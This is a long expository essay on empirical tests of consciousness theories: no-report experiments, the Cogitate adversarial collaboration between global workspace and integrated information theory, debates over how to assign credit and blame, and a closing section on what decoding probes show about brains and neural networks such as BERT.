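In rivalry, the person always sees something, so researchers need another sign of perception to study the difference between seeing something and seeing nothing. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, flashed a face for 50 milliseconds, so faintly that participants noticed it about half the time. Participants had to report the faces in some parts of the screen and ignore those in others. After a face they reported seeing, their pupils widened, they blinked more, and they made fewer microsaccades, the tiny jumps the eyes make while a person looks at one spot. The researchers trained a machine-learning classifier to recognize this pattern using the faces participants had to report, then used it to sort the ignored faces into seen and unseen.

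Sixty-five people did this task with EEG and 65 did it in an fMRI scanner, and many took part in both. The researchers also had data from a version in which people reported every face, with EEG recordings from 57 people and fMRI scans from 34.

In EEG, researchers average the voltage over many trials to find the waves that follow a stimulus. Kronemer and colleagues found that seen faces produced a stronger negative wave between 175 and 225 milliseconds, called the visual awareness negativity, than unseen faces did. This wave was about as strong for ignored faces as for reported ones. Later waves, including the P3 at 350 to 650 milliseconds, depended on whether people reported the faces.

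This early timing fits RPT better than the fMRI results do. Three seconds after participants saw a face, activity had risen in the visual areas and the thalamus, but also in attention and control networks that include parts of the frontal lobes, whether or not participants had to report. By six seconds, most of the increases in the control networks remained only when participants had to report.

A proponent of GNWT could treat the early frontal activity as the workspace. But fMRI can't time activity as precisely as EEG can, because blood flow lags neural activity by seconds. The scan can't show whether the frontal neurons fired 200 or 700 milliseconds after the face appeared, so a proponent of RPT can say they fired later, when the participant thought about the face. Kronemer and colleagues admit that participants were free to do this, but reply that the faces they had to report kept them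 occupied, which probably reduced such thoughts without eliminating them.

Kronemer and colleagues also ran the classifier on the gaps between faces, and it still labelled some moments "perceived". At those moments, EEG showed no stimulus-related waves, but fMRI showed increases in many of the same regions, including frontal ones. They suggest that participants may have become aware of something else, perhaps a sound or a thought. Another explanation is that the classifier detects arousal, which often accompanies seeing a faint face but also varies by itself. To address this, they separately estimated the activity linked to pupils, blinks and microsaccades and removed it from the results. Most of the network remained, including frontal regions. This correction accounts for activity linked to the eyes, but it can't show that the person saw a face on every trial the classifier labelled "perceived".

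### The P3b

The P3b is the part of the P3 wave that is strongest over the back of the head. Workspace theorists had treated it as a signature of consciousness because it often appeared when people reported a stimulus and was missing when they didn't. The no-report experiments have provided evidence against this idea.

Michael Pitts and colleagues (2014) used inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Participants first did a distracting task while an unexpected shape appeared, and about half of them missed it. The researchers then asked about the shape, and participants repeated the task knowing about it. In the last phase, the shape became the target. Becoming aware of the shape did not produce a P3, but having to respond to it did. However, the last phase differed from the others in more than the report, because the shape was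 now the target and participants had been looking at it for longer.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion by directly comparing report and no-report conditions. They linked the P3b to processing after perception because it appeared when participants reported the stimuli and disappeared when they didn't.

Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, pointed out that the P3b might have disappeared in experiments without reports because the experience was fainter. People attend less to things they don't have to report, and attention affects how vivid things look. They had 48 people watch striped patches while counting occasional green rings, then unexpectedly asked them to adjust a patch until it looked like the ones they had just seen. The patches had a contrast of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but participants set theirs to 0.33 on average.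 After a later round in which they had to report the tilt of each patch, they set it to 0.57. In a control experiment, another 48 people did two rounds with reports, and their settings didn't differ significantly between rounds, so practice alone doesn't explain the gap.

Chen and colleagues then recorded EEG from 22 people and analysed the data from 20. The P3b again vanished when participants were counting rings. In other trials, the researchers cut the patches' real contrast to 0.3 and had participants report them. Participants remembered a contrast of 0.39, against 0.60 for the full-strength patches, and the P3b did not measurably change. This drop in apparent contrast was nearly as large as the one in the first experiment, so faintness is unlikely to explain why the P3b vanished during ring counting.

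The argument has two gaps. A study of 20 people could have missed a small change in the P3b, and a patch that looks faint because someone ignored it may differ from one that is physically faint. Chen and colleagues also note that ignored patches might fade faster from memory.

Defenders of GNWT have a more direct reply. On this theory, a stimulus that gets no attention doesn't enter the workspace, so the ring-counters may not have consciously seen every patch. If they didn't, GNWT predicts the missing P3b. They must have noticed some patches, because they could still set a contrast afterwards, but nobody asked them about each one. This reply is less attractive because researchers sympathetic to the workspace have themselves given up the P3b after finding a better candidate.

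### A late split without a task

The candidate comes from Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. They played 20 participants vowels hidden in noise, at five levels around the point where people can just hear them. In an active session, participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks, such as answering quiz questions or clicking when a green circle appeared.

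GNWT predicts that a sound near threshold either ignites the workspace or doesn't. The same vowel should therefore produce strong activity on some trials and none on others. If perception is gradual, the vowel should produce middling activity every time. The average over trials may look the same in both cases, so Sergent and colleagues examined how much the activity varied from trial to trial. Suppose a proportion *p* of the trials ignite, the ignited trials exceed the rest by an amount *d*, and both kinds are equally noisy. Then:

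variance across trials = noise + p(1 − p)d²

The second term is largest, at 0.25*d*², when half the trials ignite, and falls to 0.09*d*² when 10 or 90 per cent do. Ignition should therefore make variability peak near threshold, which a gradual process with steady noise would not do.

In the active session, the bulge appeared about 250 milliseconds after the vowel. The gradual model fitted better before then, and the splitting model fitted better from 250 to about 700 milliseconds. The splitting model, which the researchers had fitted without using any reports, also predicted on single trials whether the participant would report hearing the vowel. Given one heard trial and one unheard trial at random, it identified the heard one more than 75 per cent of the time.

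Reports are yes-or-no decisions, though, so the split might come from deciding. The passive session tested this. The P300 (another name for the P3) disappeared, but other late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds. This activity had a different distribution over the scalp and still showed the bulge. A classifier trained on the active session could recognise nearly all the late activity in the passive one, but a classifier trained on the passive session failed to recognise part of the active response. One would expect this if the active response were the passive response plus activity involved in deciding.

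At random moments in the passive session, the screen displayed the question "What is on your mind just now?" Participants chose the sound 19 per cent of the time, and activity 250 to 700 milliseconds after the preceding vowel predicted when they would do so. Sergent and colleagues worried that people who had already done the active session might keep silently judging the vowels, so they tested seven more people who did only the passive session. They found the same pattern in this group and in five others who heard pure tones instead of vowels.

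This is probably the best no-report evidence for GNWT, since ignition is a distinctive prediction of the theory and it occurred without a task. But Sergent and colleagues had to revise the theory to fit their other results. They propose that when there is no task, information spreads through a "global playground", a smaller network that shares it for a few hundred milliseconds without a particular purpose. When there is a task, decision-making areas join the network, and it becomes a global workspace.

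The playground may not be global. The researchers estimated that the signals came partly from some lower frontal areas in both sessions, and that an area involved in planning movement was active only when there was a task. They acknowledge that EEG locates activity poorly and that the frontal signals in the passive session may have leaked from the temporal lobes. If so, they found long-lasting activity in and around auditory cortex, which fits RPT at least as well.

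A follower of Lamme can also explain the timing. Sergent and colleagues call the first 200 milliseconds "preconscious" because activity hasn't yet split. But they also think activity in this period probably reflects local feedback loops in the sensory areas, and according to RPT, those loops are the experience. The later split would then determine which experiences people can report or think about. Asking people what was on their minds can't settle which view is right, because a sound can be on someone's mind only if they have access to it. Their answers were also reports, although rare ones given after the sound.

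### The frontal lobes in newer experiments

Masking also lets researchers study awareness without reports. A picture becomes invisible if other images come immediately before and after it, so researchers can predict from the timing alone whether people will see it. *Decoding perceptual awareness across the brain with a no-report fMRI masking paradigm* (Hatamimajoumerd et al., 2022) used this method in two conditions. In one, participants reported whether they had seen an animal or an object. In the other, they watched the same sequences and counted green disks. Without reports, the overall frontal response to visible pictures disappeared, as in Frässle's experiment, but a classifier could still distinguish visible from invisible trials using the detailed pattern of frontal activity.

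Two no-report studies could disagree about the frontal lobes only because one measured the amount of activity and the other its pattern. The contrastive method was meant to keep the images and their timing exactly the same in visible and invisible trials. Masking makes them differ, so part of the frontal pattern might reflect the masks.

An EEG preprint from April 2026, *Posterior but not frontal neural signatures of subjective visibility*, found that the signals that tracked visibility came from the back of the head. Participants looked at clearly visible stripes on the left or right of the screen without reporting anything, and the researchers trained classifiers to tell from the EEG which side the stripes were on. By training on trials without reports, they hoped to pick up only signals that don't depend on reporting. They then applied the classifiers to a separate task in which participants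 rated the visibility of masked stripes.

This is evidence against a frontal workspace that carries the location of what a person sees. It is weaker evidence against higher-order theories, because in those theories a frontal state might represent how reliable the visual signal is. Such a state could be the same for stripes on the left and on the right, in which case a classifier trained to distinguish left from right would not detect it.

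Researchers have also returned to inattentional blindness, this time using a video game. In a conference poster, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) identified two successive stages in the brain's response to the game. Two stages would be consistent with RPT being right about the first and GNWT about the second, but proponents would still have to agree on which stage is the experience.

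### The bored monkey

Block's main objection is that people can think about what they see without being asked to. Suppose a monkey spends hours looking at stripes that seem to move up, then down, then up, with nothing to do except keep its eyes still. It may well think something like "up again" whenever the stripes seem to go up, and an electrode in its prefrontal cortex might detect the thought. Block thinks ordinary mind-wandering would be less of a problem because thoughts about lunch, unlike thoughts about the stripes, don't change whenever the percept does.

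Block concludes that researchers need a no-cognition experiment, or more exactly one in which any thoughts after perception are the same for both percepts. Researchers can't stop a person from thinking, but they may be able to change what the person sees without the person noticing, so that the person has no reason to think anything different.

He found such an experiment in work by Jan Brascamp and colleagues (2015). Each eye saw a different cloud of moving dots, and every 300 milliseconds all the dots changed direction at random. When the two clouds had different colours, participants could easily tell when their perception switched from one eye's cloud to the other's. When the clouds had the same colour, a switch looked like another change of direction, and participants did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

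Brascamp and colleagues had to show that perception still switched when the two clouds were the same colour, because people might have been seeing them merged together. In a separate test, they gave the two eyes different numbers of dots and asked how dense the cloud looked. The answers tended to match one eye's cloud, which suggests that people saw one cloud at a time. fMRI detected frontal activity at the switches when the clouds were different colours, but not when they were the same colour. Block takes this as some evidence that the visual experience depends on areas further back, and that frontal cortex gets involved when people notice a change.

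Block accepts that fMRI might be too coarse to detect a frontal signal for the difference between the two clouds, which differed only in how their dots moved. He allows that recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface could still reverse the result. Those recordings would have to use the inconspicuous dots, though, because a surgical patient watching ordinary rivalry is as free to think as the monkey.

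Ian Phillips and Jorge Morales raise another objection, which *The No-Report Paradigm* endorses. The participants experienced a change of direction every 300 milliseconds, even when there was no rivalrous switch. If frontal cortex plays the same part in experiencing both kinds of change, its activity cancels out when the two are compared. Brascamp's result would then show that the frontal lobes don't start the switches, but would leave open whether they help to make the dots conscious. This objection seems right, and the replay introduced the same weakness into Frässle's experiment.

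GNWT proponents could also deny that the unnoticed switch changes the person's experience in the relevant way. Block says that participants could have accessed each change, since the dots were in plain view, but mostly didn't pick out the ones caused by rivalry. But on GNWT, people experience only what reaches the workspace, which may be little more than "dots jumping about" both before and after the switch. Block's design removes differences in thought to isolate experience, and on some theories this also removes the difference in experience. He recognises this for one version of the higher-order theory, on which an experience requires a later thought about the perception, so a no-cognition experiment would rule that theory out before collecting any data.

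### What the signs detect

The no-report experiments still depend on reports. The eye movements in Frässle's study and the classifier in Kronemer's count as signs of perception only because they matched what people had reported earlier. If people sometimes have experiences they can't report, as Block believes, those experiences will be counted as unseen in the calibration trials, and signs based on those trials will be wrong in the same way.

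A sign of perception calibrated on people's reports may also fail when they stop reporting. *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability* notes that earlier pupil studies always gave participants some reason to keep track of perceptual switches, which mixed the effects of perception with those of the task. The researchers found that the pupil shrank a little and then widened whether people reported the switches or ignored them, but it widened well beyond its starting size only when they reported. Someone who calibrated on the large widening would therefore miss switches in people who weren't reporting. Kronemer and colleagues found similar responses for reported and ignored faces, which is reassuring, but they had to use the classifier to decide which ignored faces people had seen.

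Eye movements can also differ from what a person perceives. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* describes what happens when one eye sees stripes moving horizontally and the other sees stripes moving vertically. People perceive one direction or the other, but their eyes drift in the average of the two. Eye movements do indicate perception when the stripes move in opposite directions, which is why Frässle and colleagues used opposite directions. But the example shows that the reflex has its own mechanism, which doesn't always follow perception.

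Removing reports from an experiment may exclude some of the consequences of experience but keep processes that never become conscious. Binocular rivalry can occur between patterns that people can't see, and fruit flies show something like it. Pupil size can respond to events before people become conscious of them. If a reflex follows an unconscious stage of visual processing, activity that correlates with the reflex may belong to that stage rather than to conscious experience.

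### Schlicht's dilemma

The philosopher Schlicht combines these problems in *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically*. Researchers who rely on reports are liable to include memory, attention and decision in the NCC, and may leave out experiences that people can't report. Those who rely on reflexes are liable to include unconscious processing instead. Using both methods doesn't obviously help, because researchers still have to decide which parts of each result to discard. That decision depends on how experience relates to attention and access, which the theories disagree about. Schlicht's dilemma is about what to do with the recordings, unlike the Kleiner-Hoel dilemma, which is about whether theories can survive testing at all.

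Schlicht concedes that if introspection shows up as frontal activity, the near absence of that activity in Frässle's experiment may mean that the participants weren't introspecting. But this assumes that fMRI would have detected their thoughts. It also assumes that the missing activity reflected introspection, when a workspace theorist might say it reflected experience.

He doubts that researchers will ever obtain the right kind of correlations. That is too pessimistic about cases where the theories agree on what the subject experienced. Everyone in the dispute accepts that people still hear a clearly audible vowel when they have no task. So when the P300 vanished in Sergent's passive session, supporters of global workspace theory could stop treating it as a marker of consciousness without first settling what consciousness is.

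The dilemma is much harder to avoid where the theories disagree. Geraint Rees and colleagues studied a patient with visual extinction, a condition in which people can see an object on the left by itself but stop seeing it when another object appears on the right. When a face appeared on the left and another object appeared on the right, the patient said he didn't see the face. Yet the fusiform face area, a part of the temporal lobe that responds to faces, was almost as active as when he did report a face. Perhaps activity in this area isn't the NCC for seeing a face, or perhaps it is, but some other part of the brain's response had failed. Block prefers a third possibility, that the patient experienced the face without knowing it.

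To use this trial in a contrast, a researcher has to classify it as seen or unseen. The patient's answer can't settle which, since he would give the same answer whether he had no experience of the face or had one he couldn't access. Lamme suggested defining consciousness as recurrent processing and checking whether any took place. Schlicht objects that there are many other candidates, such as 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex, and that choosing one by definition would end the search before anyone had found the answer. Under Lamme's definition, the trial counts as seen if the face area was exchanging signals with other visual areas. A workspace theorist would count it as unseen because the patient couldn't report the face, and would then subtract the recurrent activity that Lamme was looking for.

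## What did a joint test by rival theorists settle?

In March 2018, a small group of researchers met in Seattle to plan an adversarial collaboration, in which proponents of rival theories of consciousness would design an experiment together. Stanislas Dehaene represented global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented integrated information theory (IIT). With colleagues committed to neither theory, they agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and what would count as passing or failing. The organisers hoped to avoid the problem in Yaron's database, where one could often predict from a study's design which theory it would support. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, promised "substantial evidence for one or the other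 theory".

The project, Cogitate, took seven years, and Ferrante and colleagues published the results in April 2025. Their 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Before each block, the researchers named two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and participants responded when either appeared. In a block with face and object targets, participants saw letters and symbols just as clearly but had no reason to report them, which reduced the report confound. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the pictures they could ignore.

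The researchers recorded brain activity from 120 participants with fMRI, 102 with MEG, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They used a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data to tune their methods, then registered the final analyses and ran them on the remaining 73 fMRI and 65 MEG participants.

Since everyone saw every picture, the experiment couldn't separate conscious from unconscious processing. Ferrante and colleagues accepted this because they were looking for failed predictions. If some activity is necessary for seeing a face, according to a theory, then its absence when someone plainly sees a face is evidence against that theory. Finding the activity is much weaker evidence for the theory, because it might also occur without any experience.

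### Where can researchers decode what a person sees?

IIT's proponents predicted that researchers could best decode what a person was seeing from posterior cortex, and that adding prefrontal signals wouldn't improve the decoding. GNWT's proponents predicted that prefrontal cortex would carry the content too. A theory could pass only if researchers could decode both a picture's category and its orientation (left, right or front) from that theory's region.

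The researchers trained classifiers on pictures that participants could ignore and tested them on pictures relevant to the task, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the task. Classifiers using the posterior electrodes told faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent, for about as long as the picture was on the screen. Those using the prefrontal electrodes reached about 70 per cent, and only at around 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The number of electrodes doesn't explain the gap, since there were 583 in posterior regions and 576 in prefrontal ones. But the researchers pooled electrodes across 29 patients, so these figures describe a composite brain. With fMRI, accuracy was about 75 per cent for posterior regions and 60 per cent for prefrontal ones.

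The regions differed more sharply in how accurately orientation could be decoded. Chance was now 33 per cent, and accuracy for faces at the posterior electrodes was about 95 per cent when the researchers averaged trials in small groups. Accuracy at the prefrontal electrodes was no better than chance, and Bayes factors (likelihood ratios) favoured "no orientation information" there by between 5 and 9 to 1. The fMRI results were similar. MEG accuracy in prefrontal cortex was 35 per cent, and even that signal may have leaked from posterior areas. GNWT therefore clearly met half of the standard, but barely met the orientation half, if at all.

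Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones never improved decoding and sometimes made it worse. IIT's proponents had predicted this, but it also fits GNWT, in which the workspace broadcasts information without adding any. The result is therefore about equally likely under both theories. The registered plan also listed the decoding prediction as non-critical for IIT. IIT concerns the information a network has for itself, which may differ from what an outside observer can decode.

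### How long does the activity last?

If someone sees a face for 1.5 seconds, IIT implies that the posterior activity specifying the experience lasts just as long. GNWT's proponents instead predicted two short bursts of prefrontal activity, one 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appeared and another after it vanished, when the blank screen replaced it in the workspace. Between the bursts, the brain would store the content without sustained firing.

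Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Twelve did so for every kind of picture, and 13 did so only for some kinds, mostly faces. Even among the 53 electrodes that responded most strongly to faces, only 8 showed sustained activity. Still, both the activity and the information about category were sustained, so IIT passed this part of the test. It did less well on orientation, because information about which way a face was turned had faded after half a second, while the face was still on the screen. The MEG data supported neither theory.

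In prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one at stimulus onset and one at offset. The prefrontal response at onset was strong, so the experiment did find ignition, but not at offset.

The same analysis detected paired responses at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could find them. An exploratory search found only one prefrontal electrode that responded at both onset and offset, but it responded after 0.15 seconds, earlier than GNWT predicts. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that insensitivity can't explain the missing response. That is mostly right, though an offset response might be weaker than an onset response and so easier to miss.

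### Which areas synchronise?

Both theories also predicted which brain areas would synchronise while a person saw a picture. IIT predicted that the first visual areas, V1 and V2, would synchronise with areas further along the visual pathway that respond most strongly to faces or objects. This synchrony would be in the gamma range, a band of fast rhythms, and last as long as the experience. GNWT predicted that the face or object areas would synchronise briefly with prefrontal cortex.

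The registered measure was pairwise phase consistency:

consistency = average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k

Here θⱼ is how far one site's rhythm runs ahead of the other's on trial j. If the lead is the same on every trial, every cosine is 1 and so is the average. If the lead varies at random, the average is about 0.

Both theories failed on this measure. The electrodes picked up synchrony between V1/V2 and the face and object areas, but it ended within 0.75 seconds, stayed below 25 hertz, and mostly reflected the areas reacting to the same picture at the same time. They picked up no content-specific synchrony with prefrontal cortex in GNWT's time window. The evidence that the predicted synchrony was absent was modest, with Bayes factors of 1.15 to 4.9 against IIT's prediction and 2.6 to 5.3 against GNWT's. A Bayes factor of 1.15 barely changes the odds. Only 12 electrodes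 were in V1/V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

Ferrante and colleagues then tried a second measure, which they hadn't registered, of whether the strength of two signals rises and falls together. This time prefrontal cortex was linked with both the face and the object areas, in the gamma range and at the time GNWT predicted. Links with V1/V2 were brief for objects and scarce for faces. Later accounts often credit GNWT with the third prediction, but this success depends on a measure chosen after the registered one had failed. The researchers had a sensible reason to switch, since noise easily spoils estimates of phase, but the second measure was a less risky test of GNWT than the first.

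### What each side gave up

IIT's proponents counted two of the three predictions as supported and said the results corroborated the claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness. The experiment couldn't show this, because all the participants had working prefrontal cortices, which responded whenever a picture appeared. Recurrent processing theory (RPT) also predicts good decoding from posterior areas, and its proponents could equally count the sustained activity as support.

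They questioned two auxiliary assumptions to explain the missing synchrony. The first was that the synchrony would be in the gamma range. They now think this may have been wrong, since slower rhythms may be better at linking areas. The second was that the recordings were good enough to detect it. They cited the shortage of electrodes in V1/V2 and complained that the analysis had included sites without sustained activity, which the registered plan would have excluded. But Ferrante and colleagues report similar results with only the active sites. Slower rhythms don't support the prediction either, because the slow synchrony was also brief.

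IIT's proponents also suggested that tiny eye jumps could explain the missing synchrony and the fading orientation signal. Participants seem to have made more of these jumps after the first half-second. Each jump moves the picture on the retina, so different neurons in V1/V2 would then carry the signal, and an analysis that followed the same sites would lose it. Researchers could test this by comparing trials with and without such jumps.

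Ferrante and colleagues had assumed that going from a face to a blank screen is an obvious change in experience, which the workspace would have to register. GNWT's proponents later dropped this assumption. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a follow-up in monkeys and mice, with predictions supplied by proponents of both theories. They write that GNWT predicts ignition when a picture disappears only if the participant is aware of the disappearance. This condition is reasonable for pictures that people had no reason to time.

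The follow-up revises a second assumption. Cogitate tested a version of GNWT in which the workspace held its contents silently between updates. If no update came, the person should have kept experiencing the face after it vanished, which is hard to believe. According to Gibbons and colleagues, GNWT now predicts that the workspace actively maintains a content for as long as the person is conscious of it. This solves that problem but fits the Cogitate recordings badly, because prefrontal cortex carried information about category only briefly. Either people stopped being conscious of a face while they were still looking at it, or another part of the workspace, perhaps in parietal cortex, was maintaining it.

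GNWT's defenders can attribute the weak prefrontal decoding to the limits of the recordings. An electrode or an fMRI signal averages over many neurons, so if prefrontal neurons for "left" and "right" are intermingled, the average will look the same for both. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they had no single-neuron recordings. Earlier recordings from monkeys' prefrontal neurons did reveal what the animals were perceiving. GNWT's defenders could also give up the assumption that everything in plain view enters the workspace. Perhaps participants accessed "a face" but not which way it was turned. Ferrante and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that prefrontal cortex broadcasts categories and leaves out details, but they point out that the region's role in consciousness would then need to be redefined.

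### Credit and blame

Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, describes what he calls a one-way ratchet. When a theory's prediction succeeds, its proponents claim support for the whole theory, but when a prediction fails, they blame an electrode or a frequency band. He argues that a success should support a part of the theory only if a failure would have counted against that part.

The argument begins with probabilities. Suppose an experiment has *n* possible outcomes. For each outcome, let δ be its probability under theory A minus its probability under theory B. Each theory's probabilities add up to 1, so the differences cancel out:

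δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ = 0

If one outcome would favour A, at least one other must favour B, provided both theories assign probabilities to the outcomes. GNWT and IIT did not do this for Cogitate. Chis-Ciure therefore adds that proponents should write down, before the results are in, which part of the theory each possible outcome would count against. Afterwards, they may publicly claim support for no part of the theory deeper than those they listed.

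Cogitate was registered as a test of each theory's account of where and how the brain produces consciousness. It did not test the core of IIT, which identifies consciousness with integrated information. Dehaene complained that "none of the massive mathematical backbone of IIT" had been tested. But the core claim of his own theory, that broadcasting makes information conscious, wherever in the brain it happens, was not tested either. So if the missing synchrony counts only against IIT's ideas about posterior cortex, the sustained activity can support only those ideas.

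The rule doesn't measure how strongly a result supports its target, and it wouldn't stop cautious theorists from testing only trivial assumptions. But it would make their caution visible and limit what they could claim afterwards. They can still revise a theory, but the revised version needs its own supporting evidence, and the failed prediction still counts against the version that made it.

Researchers could instead ask how central a prediction is to its theory, but they don't agree on how to measure this. Chis-Ciure notes that Niccolò Negro once judged Cogitate's predictions to be quite peripheral, because deriving them takes many assumptions about the brain. Negro and others later drew IIT as a network of claims and scored it with PageRank, which rates a node by the links leading to it. By this measure, the prediction about synchrony was the most important neural one.

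### Progress instead of elimination

Negro, in *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, argues that it's a mistake to expect such an experiment to eliminate a theory. He contrasts Cogitate with the 1919 expeditions that measured how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's 0.87. The expeditions measured 1.98 and 1.61, which would have been very unlikely if Newton had been right. IIT predicts good decoding from posterior cortex, but other theories do too, so that result would not be very unlikely if IIT were false. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) counts more than 20 theories that researchers still take seriously.

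Negro prefers the approach of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which Ferrante and colleagues also adopted. Lakatos thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of claims that its members protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change. He judged a programme by how it changes in response to failures. It is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain the failures away. An experiment can't replace a degenerating programme, though a better programme eventually may.

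It isn't always clear what counts as a new prediction. Negro discusses George Sperling's 1960 experiments, in which people glimpsed a grid of letters and could report only four or five of them, yet could report almost any single row if a cue picked it out immediately afterwards. This suggests that they had seen more than they could report. The result is decades older than IIT, but Tononi didn't build IIT to explain it, so on Lakatos's later view it can still count as a successful prediction. It gives less support to RPT, because Victor Lamme used it as part of the motivation for his theory. The fact that people can lose the cerebellum without losing consciousness gives more support to RPT than to IIT, because IIT's proponents had it in mind from the start, while RPT wasn't built to explain it.

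Lakatos's approach describes how the two sides behaved and explains why keeping a theory after one bad result can be rational. But it sets no deadline, so a proponent can always say that the programme needs more time. Dehaene, for example, said that a proper evaluation should wait for Cogitate's second experiment. Chis-Ciure objects that Lakatos judges a whole series of theories and doesn't say what a particular result supports now.

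Even so, the follow-up by Gibbons and colleagues gives some idea of which revisions are progressive. IIT again has to show synchrony that lasts as long as the stimulus, this time with probes that record individual neurons. This puts IIT at real risk, and a second failure would be harder to attribute to the electrodes. GNWT has only a "weak theoretical commitment" to an offset response, so another failure to find one would count little against it. It needs only information around the onset of the stimulus to pass the timing test, so its new claim about active maintenance is hardly at risk either. GNWT's decoding prediction is riskier than before, because it now requires decoding from parietal as well as prefrontal cortex.

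Gibbons and colleagues will also disrupt prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light to silence neurons in mice. This should be more informative than recording alone, but the criteria allow another tie. GNWT passes if the disruption changes decoding from parietal cortex in monkeys and reduces it in mice. IIT passes if decoding from parietal or sensory areas stays above chance. If decoding accuracy fell from 90 to 70 per cent, with chance at 50, both theories would pass.

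The Cogitate results didn't eliminate either theory, and the leading proponents of both kept their views. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, writing in *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2025), expected this. He cites Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who advised the project, for the idea that such collaborations can succeed even if the adversaries don't change their minds, because everyone else may change theirs. Outsiders do have reason to change some views, because the version of GNWT with silent storage and a prefrontal ignition at every visible change now looks improbable, as does sustained gamma synchrony as IIT's proponents described it. Before Cogitate, neither side had to say whether its theory depended on these claims. The format did less to improve the tone of the debate. After the team announced its first results in 2023, a public dispute broke out over whether IIT was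 a scientific theory. Seth thinks the charge of pseudoscience was unwarranted.

### INTREPID

A second collaboration compares IIT with two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. These are neurorepresentationalism, led by Cyriel Pennartz, and active inference, led by Karl Friston, according to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page. In *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) set out the hypotheses and separate predictions that bear on a theory's core from those that bear on its auxiliary assumptions. They also plan to combine all the experiments' results into one quantitative measure of support for each theory, which Cogitate lacked. The main results still appear to be pending as of December 2026.

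According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), one of INTREPID's questions is whether inactive neurons can contribute to consciousness. On IIT, inactive neurons contribute only while they can fire, so disabling them should change a person's experience even though no neuron's firing changes. Negro calls this prediction bold because no other neuroscientific theory makes it, and it is much closer to IIT's core than any prediction in Cogitate.

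The prediction may also be very hard to test. If the disabled neurons would have stayed silent anyway, the rest of the brain, including the areas that produce speech and movement, receives the same signals as before. The subject should then give the same report whether or not the experience has changed. To get evidence for the prediction, researchers would need a sign of experience that doesn't depend on what the remaining neurons do, or a reason to expect that disabling silent neurons affects the others in some further way.

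## What does it show that information can be decoded from a network?

Classifiers can identify parts of speech from BERT's activations, and they can tell faces from objects using recordings from prefrontal cortex. In both cases, someone with the recordings can work out something about the input. At least five explanations could account for such a result:

1. The network uses the information to produce its output.
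2. The network carries the information but never uses it.
3. The probe worked out the property itself from other information in the activations.
4. The probe detected a different property that goes with the labelled one in the data.
5. The result is a statistical artefact, such as a lucky hit among many tests.

Researchers who train a probe usually hope to show that the network uses the information. A high score fits all five explanations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

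### A feature that nothing reads

Imagine a tiny network that judges whether a film review is positive. Its input is two numbers: *a* is 1 if the review is positive, and *b* is 1 if the review is in French. The first layer copies both, so its activations are (*a*, *b*). The output layer then computes:

output = 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*

A probe trained to detect French reviews only has to check the second activation, so it scores 100 per cent. But setting that activation to zero makes no difference to the output:

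| Review | Activations | Probe says French? | Output | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, English | (0, 0) | No | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, French | (0, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, English | (1, 0) | No | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, French | (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

If the weight on *b* were 0.5 instead of 0, the network would use the language of the review, but the activations and the probe's score would be the same. The score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the network using the information and merely carrying it, and training a better probe won't change this.

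The same network shows how a probe can compute a property that the network doesn't. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to identify reviews that are either positive or French but not both. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four kinds of review correctly, but a more powerful probe can get all four right by computing *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

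Real transformers can easily carry information they don't use, because whatever was in the original token vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it out. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that models can encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require, a result cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

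### Decoding from the visual system

Neuroscientists often assume that a pattern of brain activity probably represents any information they can decode from it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because researchers rarely know what a classifier relies on.

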